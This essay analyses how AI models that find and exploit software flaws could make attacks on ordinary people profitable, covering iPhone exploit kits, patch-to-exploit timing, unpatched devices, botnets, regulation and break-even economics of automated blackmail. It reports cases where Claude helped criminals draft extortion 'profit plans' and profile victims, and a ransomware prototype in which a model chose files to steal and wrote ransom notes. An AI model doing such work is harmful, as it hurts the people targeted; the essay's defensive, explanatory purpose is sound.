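The phone security company iVerify analysed the kit separately, and SecurityWeek reported that both analyses describe the same 23 exploits. Briefly's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit* explains that iVerify's figure of 42,000 infected devices is an estimate, based on a partner's count of connections to one of the criminals' servers. Press reports often repeated the figure, and The CyberWire gave it as a minimum. iVerify's *First Known Mass iOS Attack* says that the criminals mostly used pornography and cryptocurrency sites. CyberScoop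 (2026) reported that the kit may have begun as a leaked US government tool.

Nobody has established how Coruna changed hands, but Google thinks the transfer points to an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) notes that Apple had patched all the flaws before Google saw anyone attack them with Coruna, so they were no longer zero-days by then. The kit worked on iOS versions up to 17.2.1, released in December 2023. It did not work on phones with current software or phones in Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting.

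DarkSword, a chain of six exploits, attacked newer phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used it since November 2025, in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Some of the flaws it exploited were zero-days when the attacks began. In Ukraine, the attackers again planted it on ordinary websites, and the software they installed copied messages, photos, location history, health records and cryptocurrency data. Holland & Knight called this mass exploitation. But most of the known attackers were spies rather than thieves, so DarkSword is weaker evidence than Coruna that criminals were robbing ordinary people.

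Then somebody published a version of DarkSword on the code-sharing site GitHub. Matthias Frielingsdorf of iVerify warned that criminals would start using it and that "there is no iOS expertise required", as quoted by 9to5Mac. Other experts told CyberScoop that Apple's defences remained elite.

Coruna is stronger evidence against premise 3 than against premise 2, which it doesn't strictly refute because the thieves used old flaws rather than new ones. A criminal group got hold of working iPhone exploits, probably for much less than it would have cost to develop them, and used them on everyone it could reach. That suggests that the cost of exploits had been protecting these people. But this is only one case, and the thieves went after cryptocurrency, which is unusually easy to steal, so it is weaker evidence about people who keep none on their phones.

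AI was not the cause, because the exploits were in use by early 2025, when models could not yet do such work. Google did think that a chatbot might have written some comments in the thieves' own code. Coruna still shows what criminals do when exploits become cheap, whatever the reason.

### The cost hidden in "with enough effort"

This argument is mistaken because flaws that attackers could find "with enough effort" were not freely available, and AI reduces that effort. Similarly, anyone in 1950s London could telephone Australia with enough money, but the price kept almost everyone from calling just to chat.

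This is the main objection, and it applies to premise 3. That premise can be false even if premises 1 and 2 are true, because there may have been plenty of flaws but none cheap enough to use against Ruth. University of Queensland's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing* (2026) similarly suggests that models like Mythos could change the "basic economics" of cybersecurity. Premise 1 also covers only *skilled* attackers. The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that AI is rapidly changing the relation between what people know and what they can do. His point would apply to Ruth's former partner, who may have had the motive all along.

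The evidence that costs have fallen includes a complicated Linux exploit that Mythos Preview built in under a day for less than $2,000. Professional testers said that some of its other exploits would have taken them weeks. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that make an attack tedious rather than impossible to weaken the most, since tedium is not an obstacle for a model. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models too. None of this evidence shows the cost of a complete attack on a current iPhone. The Linux exploit used flaws that were already public, and worked only for someone with access to the machine.

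Suppose the price of the hypothetical phone exploit chain nevertheless fell from $2 million to $20,000. If it still lasted for 1,000 phones, it would cost $20 per phone. A thief who finds something to steal on one phone in fifty would then need to take $1,000 from that phone to break even, instead of $100,000. He would also worry less about the chain being discovered, because he could afford another.

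Someone who accepts all this can still defend the conclusion in premise 4, but needs a different reason. The obvious one is that attackers have trouble turning a break-in into money. That still protects Ruth's bank account fairly well, but not cryptocurrency or her private messages. Whether automation also makes it cheaper for attackers to deal with each victim after the break-in is a separate question.

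A more modest defence is that exploits will remain a small part of the problem. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, makes this argument about organisations. It accepts that Mythos matters but rejects as a "bad narrative" the claim that autonomous zero-day attacks are now the average organisation's main problem. Exploits may well be a small part of Ruth's problem too, but the risk they pose to her could still increase.

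### Makers can find the flaws first

The better reason for optimism is that the companies whose software Ruth uses can search it for flaws with the same models. A company that finds a flaw first can send one update to hundreds of millions of devices, while an attacker still has to get his exploit onto each phone. Schneier (2026) wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the 271 flaws repaired in Firefox "will never again be available to attackers". Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, went further, saying that such defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all".

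Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Mozilla's official security notice credits Claude with only three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One entry can cover many bugs, so the two numbers may be compatible, but not every repaired bug would have let an attacker take over a computer. Holley's hope also depends on the models finding old flaws faster than new code adds them.

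Repairs are especially effective against chains. If an attack needs three particular flaws, and the maker has an 80% chance of having repaired each one independently of the others, the chance that all three still work is only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Attackers can replace a repaired flaw with another, and a good model helps them do it, so the real advantage is smaller. But if faster repairs meant the $20,000 chain stopped working after 100 phones instead of 1,000, it would cost $200 per phone, and the thief would have to take $10,000 from his one victim in fifty to break even. That is ten times what he would need without the faster repairs, though still a tenth of what he needed when the chain cost $2 million.

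Apple's response to the iPhone kits shows that fixes can reach even older devices. Google reported DarkSword's six flaws in late 2025, and Apple had fixed them all by the release of iOS 26.3. AppleInsider's *You are out of time to update* also lists updates for versions as old as iOS 15, and Apple said it had issued an emergency update on 11 March for devices that couldn't run recent software. Apple will have to keep fixing flaws, because researchers at the security firm Calif used Mythos Preview to get past Apple's protections, according to *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*.

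AIhub's *Why the world's banks are so worried about Anthropic's latest AI model* (2026) advises people to keep their phones and computers up to date, and to expect many more updates than before, rather than to withdraw their savings. Prompt updating matters more now because attackers can also use the models to exploit flaws that already have fixes. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, it picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to build an exploit from them succeeded.

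## Devices that are updated late or never

A published fix reveals the flaw it repairs, because attackers can compare the program before and after the fix. With open-source software, they only have to read a few changed lines. Windows takes more work because its source code is secret, so specialists first have to reconstruct readable code from the finished program.

The time attackers needed to work out a flaw and build an exploit used to protect most people. The WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Someone who installs updates after nineteen days, as Ruth did, would have had the fix before WannaCry spread and before any of those 16 flaws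 was exploited.

### From fix to exploit in hours

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave several Claude models 18 recent fixes to the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The models received the changed lines and copies of that component from before and after each fix, but no internet access and no description of the flaw. They first had to make the old copy crash without crashing the repaired one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model whose safeguards Anthropic had switched off for the test, built two. The component ran outside the full browser, so a real attack would also need to get past Firefox's sandbox.

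Firefox's programmers work in public, so a fix appears in the source code before it reaches users. For these 18 fixes, the median delay between the two was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired browser, and during that time even careful users could not install the fix. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

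The same researchers tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, without source code. It gained full control of the computer through eight of them, for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. An attacker can use any of the 21 flaws only if they can already run a program on the machine, so a stranger would need another way in first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control through one rated "unlikely".

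These are laboratory results, and real attacks have changed much less. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the records of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 newly published flaws within a month, in line with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024, even though the number of published flaws had risen sharply. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Garrity concludes that the impact so far has been "real but modest". His data end in June, the month Anthropic first released a model of this class to the public, and well before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became available.

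*M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), puts the average time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at minus seven days, down from 63 days in 2018 according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative average means many of these attacks began before a fix existed, so it is a poor measure of how fast attackers turn a published fix into an attack. Kutscher doesn't attribute the 2025 breaches to AI either.

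### How many devices an attacker finds open

Suppose a fix reaches 80% of a billion devices in two weeks. The number still exposed on any other day depends on the shape of the curve, which has to be assumed. In the simplest version, the same fraction of the remaining devices gets the fix every day, where t is the number of days since its release:

exposed devices = 1 billion × 0.2^(t/14)

This version is too optimistic in the long run, because some devices never get the fix. The second version assumes that 10% never do, and that the other 900 million follow a curve of the same kind:

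exposed devices = 100 million + 900 million × (1/9)^(t/14)

| Exploit arrives on | Exposed if every device updates eventually | Exposed if 10% never update |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 795 million | 758 million |
| Day 14 | 200 million | 200 million |
| Day 60 | 1 million | 100 million |

In the last column, an attacker who is ready on day 2 instead of day 60 finds 658 million more vulnerable devices. Nearly all of them belong to people who would have installed the fix anyway. Faster exploits therefore mostly take protection away from people like Ruth, who update a bit late.

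The 100 million devices that never update gain little when attackers are slow, because they will still be vulnerable on day 600. Their risk rises because exploits get cheaper. They used to be fairly safe from any flaw that nobody thought worth weeks of expert work, but at $2,000 per exploit, many more flaws are worth exploiting. Even then, as Xiao and colleagues point out, an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

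Some real updates spread faster than in this example. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service for organisations, typically offers a fix to 90% of enrolled computers within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Home computers have no administrator to enforce a deadline. Some still run Windows 10, for which Microsoft ended regular support in October 2025, and these never get the fix unless their owners have arranged extended updates.

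### Phones that no longer receive fixes

Google stopped making security fixes for Android 13 in March 2026, according to heise online's *Android 13* (2026). In October, 43.6% of active Android devices were running that version or an older one, according to Sharma (2026) in *Android 17 is barely making a dent*. Dexter (2026), in *Более миллиарда Android-устройств остались без обновлений безопасности*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts the number at 1.3 to 1.5 billion devices. If Ruth's three-year-old phone is a cheap model whose maker never moved it past Android 13, pressing the update button won't get her Google's newer security fixes.

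Google can still repair some components of these phones through its app store, such as those that handle media and network connections. It can't repair the Linux kernel, the drivers or the manufacturer's firmware this way, and Mythos Preview found ways to take full control through flaws in both the kernel and phone firmware.

Phones with a newer version of Android can also be behind on security fixes. A fix usually goes from Google to the phone's maker, which adapts and tests it, then often to the mobile network for approval, and finally to the owner. Since July 2025, Google has sent out fixes for particularly dangerous flaws every month and the rest every quarter, according to heise online's *Patchday*. That schedule made sense when attackers ignored the less dangerous flaws.

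This problem isn't new. Which?'s *More than one billion Android devices at risk of malware threats* (2020) found that 42.1% of Android users in May 2019 had versions for which Google issued no fixes that year. The share has hardly changed since, yet exploits have not become the main way to rob phone owners. Jarnecki's *Combatting Cybercrime against Mobile Devices* reports on a Google-supported meeting of 25 specialists in London in July 2025. They ranked deception, malicious apps and theft as the most serious criminal threats to British phone users, and thought zero-day exploits less relevant.

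This is probably the best evidence for the view that unpatched phones pose little risk to their owners. A billion phones were unpatched, yet criminals mostly sent texts instead of exploiting the flaws. But this evidence comes from years when a working phone exploit was expensive, and the specialists in London met before Google had described Coruna, the exploit kit that thieves used against ordinary iPhone owners.

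### What automatic updates can do

Automatic updates mean the owner doesn't have to remember to install patches. In December, Scribner (2026) told readers of *How to secure your digital life* to turn them on first. If they cut Ruth's patch gap from nineteen days to two, an exploit that is ready within hours can still reach her, but only during those two days.

Automatic updates often need the user to finish them. Firefox downloads its fixes in the background, but the old version keeps running until the user restarts the browser, and some people leave it open for weeks. Jarnecki notes that people put off updates where mobile data is expensive, and his report suggests paying or otherwise encouraging networks to deliver critical fixes free of charge. If a phone's maker has stopped producing fixes, changing the phone's settings doesn't help.

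Attackers can also hijack an update, as Scribner acknowledges, though built-in checks help ensure that it comes from the maker. For nearly everyone with a phone or computer from a known company, that risk is much smaller than the risk of going without fixes. With the cheapest television boxes, harmful software may come from the maker itself.

### Routers, cameras and television boxes

People replace their phones every few years but may keep a home router or camera until it breaks. Many of these devices never show an update prompt, and only the maker can change their software. A router is also connected directly to the internet, so an attacker may not need its owner to open anything. Garrity found new attacks in early 2026 on products from makers including TOTOLINK, Tenda, D-Link, Netgear and Linksys, all familiar names in home networking.

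Criminals gather such devices into botnets, networks of infected machines that they control remotely. The 2025 botnet BADBOX 2.0 included more than 10 million devices in 222 countries and territories. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, November 2026) describes how the security company HUMAN disrupted the successor to BADBOX 2.0, which ran mainly on cheap television boxes.

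An infected box contacts the criminals' server and receives a list of programs to download. Some play video ads in a window the owner never sees, while pretending to be well-known streaming apps. At its peak, the operation made about 40 billion ad requests a day, more than 4% of the connected-television traffic HUMAN observed. Other programs enrol the box in residential proxy networks, which sell customers the use of a household's internet address. A thief who tries stolen passwords through such a box appears to the bank to be an ordinary home user.

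The owner pays for the bandwidth and may notice nothing else. The criminals who control the box get their money from advertisers and other criminals, so they don't have to empty anyone's bank account, and they would rather not disturb an owner who might unplug it. The losses fall on the advertisers and on the people whose accounts thieves break into. Ruth could own an infected box for years without having any money stolen through it, and still lose her email account to a thief connecting through someone else's box.

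But she can't count on being left alone. *Google takes down XCPE botnet of 1.3M Android TV boxes* (2026) reports that XCPE, another botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes, had software that could take screenshots, collect account data and return after a factory reset. A third botnet, Kimwolf, used a vulnerability in the proxy services to reach other devices on the same home networks. Krebs (2026) writes in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that it infected millions of television boxes "virtually overnight".

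Most of this has little to do with finding flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong, built in the malicious software and sold criminals access to it. HUMAN also linked BADBOX 3.0 to a manufacturer. A manufacturer that installs malware itself doesn't need unpatched flaws, so a better bug-finding model would add nothing to its business. Buying from a large retailer is not much protection either. Krebs (2025), in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, found that Best Buy and Walmart were selling boxes for around $400 that relay strangers' traffic.

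Kimwolf is the better guide to what AI could change, because it needed a real vulnerability. There are thousands of little-known camera and router models, many of them no longer patched, and if exploits were easy to develop, even models with few users would be worth attacking. The direct harm to each owner might still be slight, but more infected homes would give criminals more internet connections to hide behind, and defenders would find it harder to tell a thief from a customer. Defenders can also act on a large scale. Google took down XCPE's servers and estimated that the operation would cut criminals off from at least 10 million further devices.

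### What the law requires of makers

Britain's rules came first, taking effect on 29 April 2024 under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. Makers of connected consumer products may not ship them with a shared default password. They must provide a way to report flaws and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The law covers phones, routers, cameras and television boxes, but not ordinary laptops and desktop computers. It sets no minimum length for the update period, so a maker can comply by stating a very short one.

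The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, goes further, but its main duties do not begin until 11 December 2027. From then on, makers must supply free security updates for at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the product for less time, and must normally switch automatic updates on by default. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report a vulnerability in their products to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. A separate rule already covers phone models put on the EU market since 20 June 2025. Makers that provide operating-system updates for these phones must keep those updates available for at least five years after they stop selling the model.

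The duty to supply updates will not generally cover products already on the market before December 2027, unless the maker substantially changes them later. A camera that a European family buys in 2026 may therefore still be in use in the 2030s with no one obliged to update it. Both laws also place duties on importers and shops. These may matter more for television boxes, because a manufacturer that infects its own customers' devices is unlikely to comply with rules on updates.

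## How automation could make targeted attacks on ordinary people pay

A security flaw in a phone doesn't harm its owner until somebody thinks the phone is worth attacking. Manheim calls this being "secure by apathy" in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*. Hardly anyone tries to break into a clock radio, a toy drone or the Facebook account of someone who isn't famous, so it rarely matters that they are easy to break into. He expects this protection to collapse, because it depended on hacking being fairly expensive and on attackers having richer or easier targets.

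The most detailed account of how that could happen is *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a May 2025 paper by eight researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and Carnegie Mellon University. It appeared almost a year before Mythos Preview and is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers argue that criminals have had to choose between attacking many people and putting a lot of effort into each attack, and that LLMs may let them do both.

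Ordinary ransomware just locks every victim's files. Most victims probably have something on their computer that they would pay more to protect, but finding it on a million computers would have meant searching each one separately.

In the researchers' formula for the value of an attack, cheaper bug-finding lowers only the one-time cost of the exploit. The work on each victim is hidden inside the profit per exploit, which can be written out as:

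profit per exploit = (chance that the victim pays × amount paid) − cost of the work on that victim

A model could do that work for the thief.

### Reading a stranger's files

To find out what a thief could learn from a hacked computer, the researchers used half a million emails sent or received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They first searched the emails for passwords, card numbers and social security numbers, and compared language models with a standard tool that companies use to stop such data from leaking. Precision is the share of reported passwords that were passwords.

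| Search for passwords | Standard tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | slightly over 300 | over 600 |
| Precision | just under 70% | over 95% |
| Cost | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |

The model found twice as many passwords for at least 40 times the price. The researchers calculated that this pays off if a stolen password is worth more than 40 cents. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from the totals, because people emailed passwords far more freely in Enron's time.

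They also translated 1,000 documents, half of which contained passwords, into other languages. The standard tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of the number it found in English, while the model's results varied by only about 6% between languages. Criminals' poor tools have probably given people who write in those languages some protection, which they would lose if criminals used models instead.

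A secret that someone would pay to hide is harder to recognise than a password because it can take any form. For the blackmail experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the emails of one employee at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. The clues were spread over many messages, in which he discussed groceries and errands with one woman and flirted and arranged secret meetings with another.

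Searching all 150 mailboxes this way would cost several thousand dollars, or roughly $20 or more each. If the affair was the only secret worth money, a blackmailer would have needed to get that whole amount from one man just to cover the search.

Photographs also revealed a lot. An open-weight model described 540 photos that one of the researchers had taken in 2024, and Claude summarised the descriptions. The summary included relatives' identities, dates of birth, addresses and professions, as well as medical information from a scanned invoice. This was only one volunteer, but Ruth's phone probably holds similar information. Searching strangers' pictures at random worked badly by comparison. A model flagged 210 of a million images from the public web as financially sensitive, but only 12 of them were. At about one cent per image, each useful document cost more than $800 to find.

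### Programs with few users

The researchers also looked at rarely used software that attackers had mostly ignored. They picked 200 Chrome extensions, small add-ons for the browser, with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code and flagged 54 of them as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19 vulnerabilities, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, and people also had to spend time on 35 false alarms.

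That was still too expensive. Companies with millions of users pay about $500 on average for a report of this type of flaw, so a flaw that affects a few hundred people is probably worth much less than $90.

The developers' response was more worrying than the price. The researchers reported every vulnerability, but only one developer fixed his extension, and the others never replied. Mozilla can repair 271 flaws in a single release, but a hobbyist who has lost interest in an extension won't fix a flaw even if a researcher finds it before an attacker does.

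### Prices and abilities since 2025

In 2025 the researchers conceded that several of their attacks cost too much to run at scale. They expected this to change, since OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model already found the Enron passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the blackmail search at 2026 prices. If a model as good as the one used in that search now costs a tenth as much, a mailbox that cost $20 to search would cost $2.

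Models have since improved. The researchers wrote that models weren't yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, and the ones they used couldn't produce working exploits for the extensions. Within a year, Mythos Preview could find new flaws in major operating systems and write working exploits for them. AI companies restrict access to such abilities, but a thief doesn't need them to read stolen emails. A model as good as those of early 2025 is enough, and he can download an open-weight one and run it without anyone monitoring him.

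*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of a more complete attack. The prototype contains instructions for a language model instead of finished malicious code. On a test machine, the model searched the system, picked out sensitive files, decided what to do with them and wrote a ransom note. On machines set up as personal computers, it always chose to steal the files rather than lock or destroy them. The notes typically greeted the victim by name and listed the stolen files.

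A full run cost about 70 cents at OpenAI's GPT-5 rates, and almost nothing with the smaller open-weight models that the researchers tested. These figures exclude breaking into the computer, negotiating with the victim and collecting the money, because the prototype did none of these. The researchers had also planted the sensitive files themselves.

Some criminals don't pay for the AI they use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a lone political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the keys' owners were billed. Members of an extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

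### A break-even example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A gang has broken into the mailboxes of 10,000 people, and 1 in 100 of them would pay $500 to keep something private, so threatening everyone would bring in an average of $5 per person. Reading a mailbox and writing a threat costs $100 if a gang member does it and $0.50 if a model does.

| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
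| Expected gain per person | $5 | $5 |
| Cost per person | $100 | $0.50 |
| Result per person | −$95 | +$4.50 |
| Result for 10,000 people | −$950,000 | +$45,000 |
| What each paying victim must hand over to cover the costs | $10,000 | $50 |

If the gang also spent $20,000 on the exploit it used to get into the mailboxes, the automated attack would break even at 4,445 people. Doing the attack by hand would never break even, because the gang would lose money on each person.

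Ruth was safe under the old costs because she couldn't pay $10,000, but she could pay $50. A model may also increase the gain per victim by basing the demand on what each victim can afford and the threat on what they most want to hide. Raz and colleagues expect people to be more willing to pay if the note mentions their own files, but they didn't test this on anyone.

The gang's profit could easily disappear, though. If only 1 person in 1,000 pays, the expected gain falls to $0.50 per person, which covers the work but leaves nothing to pay for the exploit. When the work cost $100 per person, halving what blackmailers could collect would have done nothing for Ruth, because nobody was attacking people like her this way. Now that the work costs $0.50, anything that makes payment less likely could make the attack not worth running.

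### Choosing victims when attempts are cheap

Cheap attempts also make it less important to choose the right victims. In Herley's example, 1 user in 10,000 was viable, and an attacker who needed 1 success in 20 had to find signs about 500 times more common among viable people than among everyone else. But how often he has to succeed depends on what each attempt costs:

required success rate = cost per attempt ÷ gain per success

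Suppose a success brings in $2,000. At $100 per attempt, the attacker does need 1 success in 20. At $0.50, he needs only 1 in 4,000, or 0.025%. Herley's condition divides this by the share of viable people:

0.00025 ÷ 0.0001 = 2.5

The signs now only have to be two and a half times more common among viable people. A postcode or job title could easily be that informative.

The attacker is also much less likely to run out of money. Herley's scammer starts with $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, so he has about a 60% chance of going broke before his first victim. If each attempt costs $0.50, he can afford 20,000 attempts, and that chance falls to about two in a billion.

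In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) think that AI agents don't have to be expert hackers to be effective. An attacker who can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost can tolerate many failures, since he loses only a few cents when a model wrongly reports a flaw.

A model could also help an attacker choose victims more accurately, so that he goes after fewer people but robs just as many. Suppose that 100 people in a million are viable victims, and that all 100 show some sign that 10% of the others also show. An attacker who relies on that sign goes after about 100,000 people. If a model finds a better sign, which all 100 show but only 0.1% of the others do, he goes after about 1,100. Attacks fall by 99%, but the same 100 people lose their money, and the people he now leaves alone are ones he couldn't have robbed anyway.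 To choose this well, he may also have had to read everybody's email, which many people would consider a serious harm in itself.

### More people who can attack

Schneier also expects AI to increase the number of attackers. Breaking into computers used to take skill, but then tools written by others let many people who understood very little about computers break into them. Security specialists mocked these people as "script kiddies". Schneier worries about who the new attackers will be, because he thinks murderous doctors are rare partly because long training instils a moral code, and someone who gets the same ability from a model hasn't had that training.

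In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), Adkins, Evron and Schneier predicted that AI would give "average criminals an outsized advantage". Anthropic's 2026 cases support this. Individuals ran campaigns against many victims at once, which Anthropic says would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

More attackers don't necessarily mean more victims. If Ruth's phone is up to date, a thousand beginners with the same tool will probably all fail in the same way. But her former partner may still know some of her passwords, and so could succeed where they fail. For people in Ruth's position, this may be the most worrying part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the break-even calculation.

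### What may stay difficult

In another of the 2025 experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to send $500 through the website of a large international bank. It worked out the necessary 11 clicks and seven text entries, at a cost of $3. But this wouldn't have worked for a real thief, because the bank requires a second confirmation before it sends money to a new recipient. AI lowered the cost of navigating the site, but a check like this would still protect Ruth's savings.

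Automation may also make cashing out somewhat easier. A criminal described in Anthropic's 2026 report had automated opening accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity checks, and kept the accounts for later use. Blackmail, like ransomware, largely avoids banks' defences.

Competition could reduce the profits. If one gang can search Ruth's mailbox for $0.50, a hundred others can too, and she can't pay them all. She also gains little by paying one thief to keep a secret if several have it. Once people understand this, fewer will pay, and the expected gain will shrink. That would eventually drive some gangs out of the business, but until then Ruth might receive more threats.

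Police attention is harder to predict. An attack that shuts down a hospital brings a major investigation, but police may do little more than record the report when someone loses $500 to a blackmailer abroad. A gang that takes small sums from thousands of people in many countries may therefore be fairly safe from the police. Defenders could still block a mass attack by recognising the repeated message or program, but a model can vary both. In Raz and colleagues' tests, no two runs produced identical code.

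### Would anyone bother with Ruth?

AI also makes it cheaper to attack companies, which have far more money than ordinary people. Raz and colleagues cite an average ransom payment of over $2 million by 2025, when gangs preferred a few prominent victims to many small ones. A criminal with a capable model might keep attacking companies and never target individuals such as school secretaries.

Whether he does depends on what he is short of. If it's only computing power, he can attack both. But in Anthropic's 2026 cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned them into money. Suppose each paying victim in the break-even example takes an hour of a gang member's time, worth $100. Since 1 in 100 pays, this adds $1 to the cost per person targeted, and the attack still makes a profit. But ten hours of this work bring in only $5,000, while the same time spent on one company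 might bring in $75,000. A gang that is short of people therefore has good reason to leave Ruth alone, but it has much less reason if a model can also conduct the conversation with the victim.

Anthropic's own conclusion is closer to the pessimists' view. It found that AI lowers attackers' costs, leaves the possible payoffs "largely unchanged" and "makes previously marginal targets viable". But most of the victims it described were organisations, so its cases are better evidence of the effect on smaller or more obscure organisations than on private people.

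Defenders can automate too. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI's effects vary too much for a single answer. One argument for a defender advantage is that defenders outnumber attackers. Herley's point about two billion users also relied on this, but the argument weakens if one attacker can run thousands of agents.

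Adkins and colleagues imagine companies whose software continuously finds and repairs its own flaws, though they call this speculation. Ruth has no security staff, so she would depend on her phone's maker, her email provider and her bank to do this for her. Some defences could be built into her devices. The 2025 researchers suggested detecting programs that search through personal files, and Raz and colleagues suggested planting decoy files that no legitimate program would open. Neither requires Ruth to do anything, which is an advantage over most security advice.

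### Cases against private people

There are few documented cases in which criminals used AI to break into ordinary people's devices and then tailored the crime to each victim. The closest cases involve only parts of such an attack.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, with ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000. Claude also wrote him "profit plans" for the data, which included the option of blackmailing individuals, such as an organisation's major donors. Anthropic did not report that he had threatened any of them, and a plan to target major donors first suggests that he, too, preferred richer victims.

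In a separate case, a member of a Russian-language crime forum used Claude to analyse data stolen from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited and built a profile of their interests and habits. The criminal had automated choosing which private individuals to target, but Anthropic did not describe any attack based on the profiles.

The clearest cases involve attackers who weren't after money. The political hacker with the stolen keys built a search engine that combined tens of millions of leaked records, including national health identifiers, with data he had stolen himself. He published it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with a European political movement. One person with an AI model had exposed a very large number of people, some of whom had probably only joined a party or donated to it.

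Governments have used models in a similar way. Anthropic found that a Chinese unit monitoring religious groups had once needed many teams of analysts, but a single office now produced thousands of investigations a month. Its targets ranged from cardinals to private citizens who, before automation, would not have been worth an analyst's time.

Other criminals find private people worth the effort even without AI. In August 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were breaking into the social media accounts of adults and children to steal intimate pictures, which they then published or used for extortion. According to SC Media's *FBI warns of rising sextortion attacks targeting social media users* (2026), the hackers used leaked passwords, fake login pages and fake customer service messages, and some victims had harmed themselves. TechSpot's *FBI warns hackers are breaking into social media accounts*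 (2026) adds that the hackers chose specific people who interested them, whether strangers or acquaintances. The warning doesn't mention AI, but a model could search a stolen account for pictures much faster than a person can.

A Chinese gang used AI to blackmail government and company employees without having to break into anything. According to 大象新闻's *警方打掉犯罪团伙* (2026), a Chinese news report, the gang collected information about the employees from websites, had someone put their faces into sexual photographs, and mailed the prints with a demand for money. They took 600,000 yuan, roughly $85,000. Police caught them because a post office worker noticed more than 20 letters with the same school as the return address and asked the headmaster about them. Police also seized over 1,800 unsent letters.

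Most of the victims avoided the police or denied that anything had happened. Some said they had done nothing wrong but couldn't have proved it to the people around them, so paying a small sum seemed easier. The gang chose victims for their positions, so Ruth's head teacher would have been a more likely target than Ruth. But the gang could have afforded to write to Ruth as well, since it would have cost only a fake photograph and a stamp.

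## Scams aimed at people and at the AI agents that act for them

Scammers, like the blackmailers with the faked photographs, don't need a flaw in anyone's phone. The parcel text could fool Ruth even if her phone had no vulnerabilities. The risk from scams therefore depends on how much human work it takes to deceive someone and how much of that work a model can do. It hardly matters here whether skilled people could always find flaws, or whether Apple and Mozilla fix them first.

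### Where the work goes

A scammer has to find a person, make contact, build trust and extract a payment. A fake parcel-delivery text attempts all of this in one message, which most people ignore. In romance baiting, the scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations, many of whom traffickers had forced to do the work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% made first contact with victims and built trust. The other 13% ran the business, took the victims' money and laundered it.

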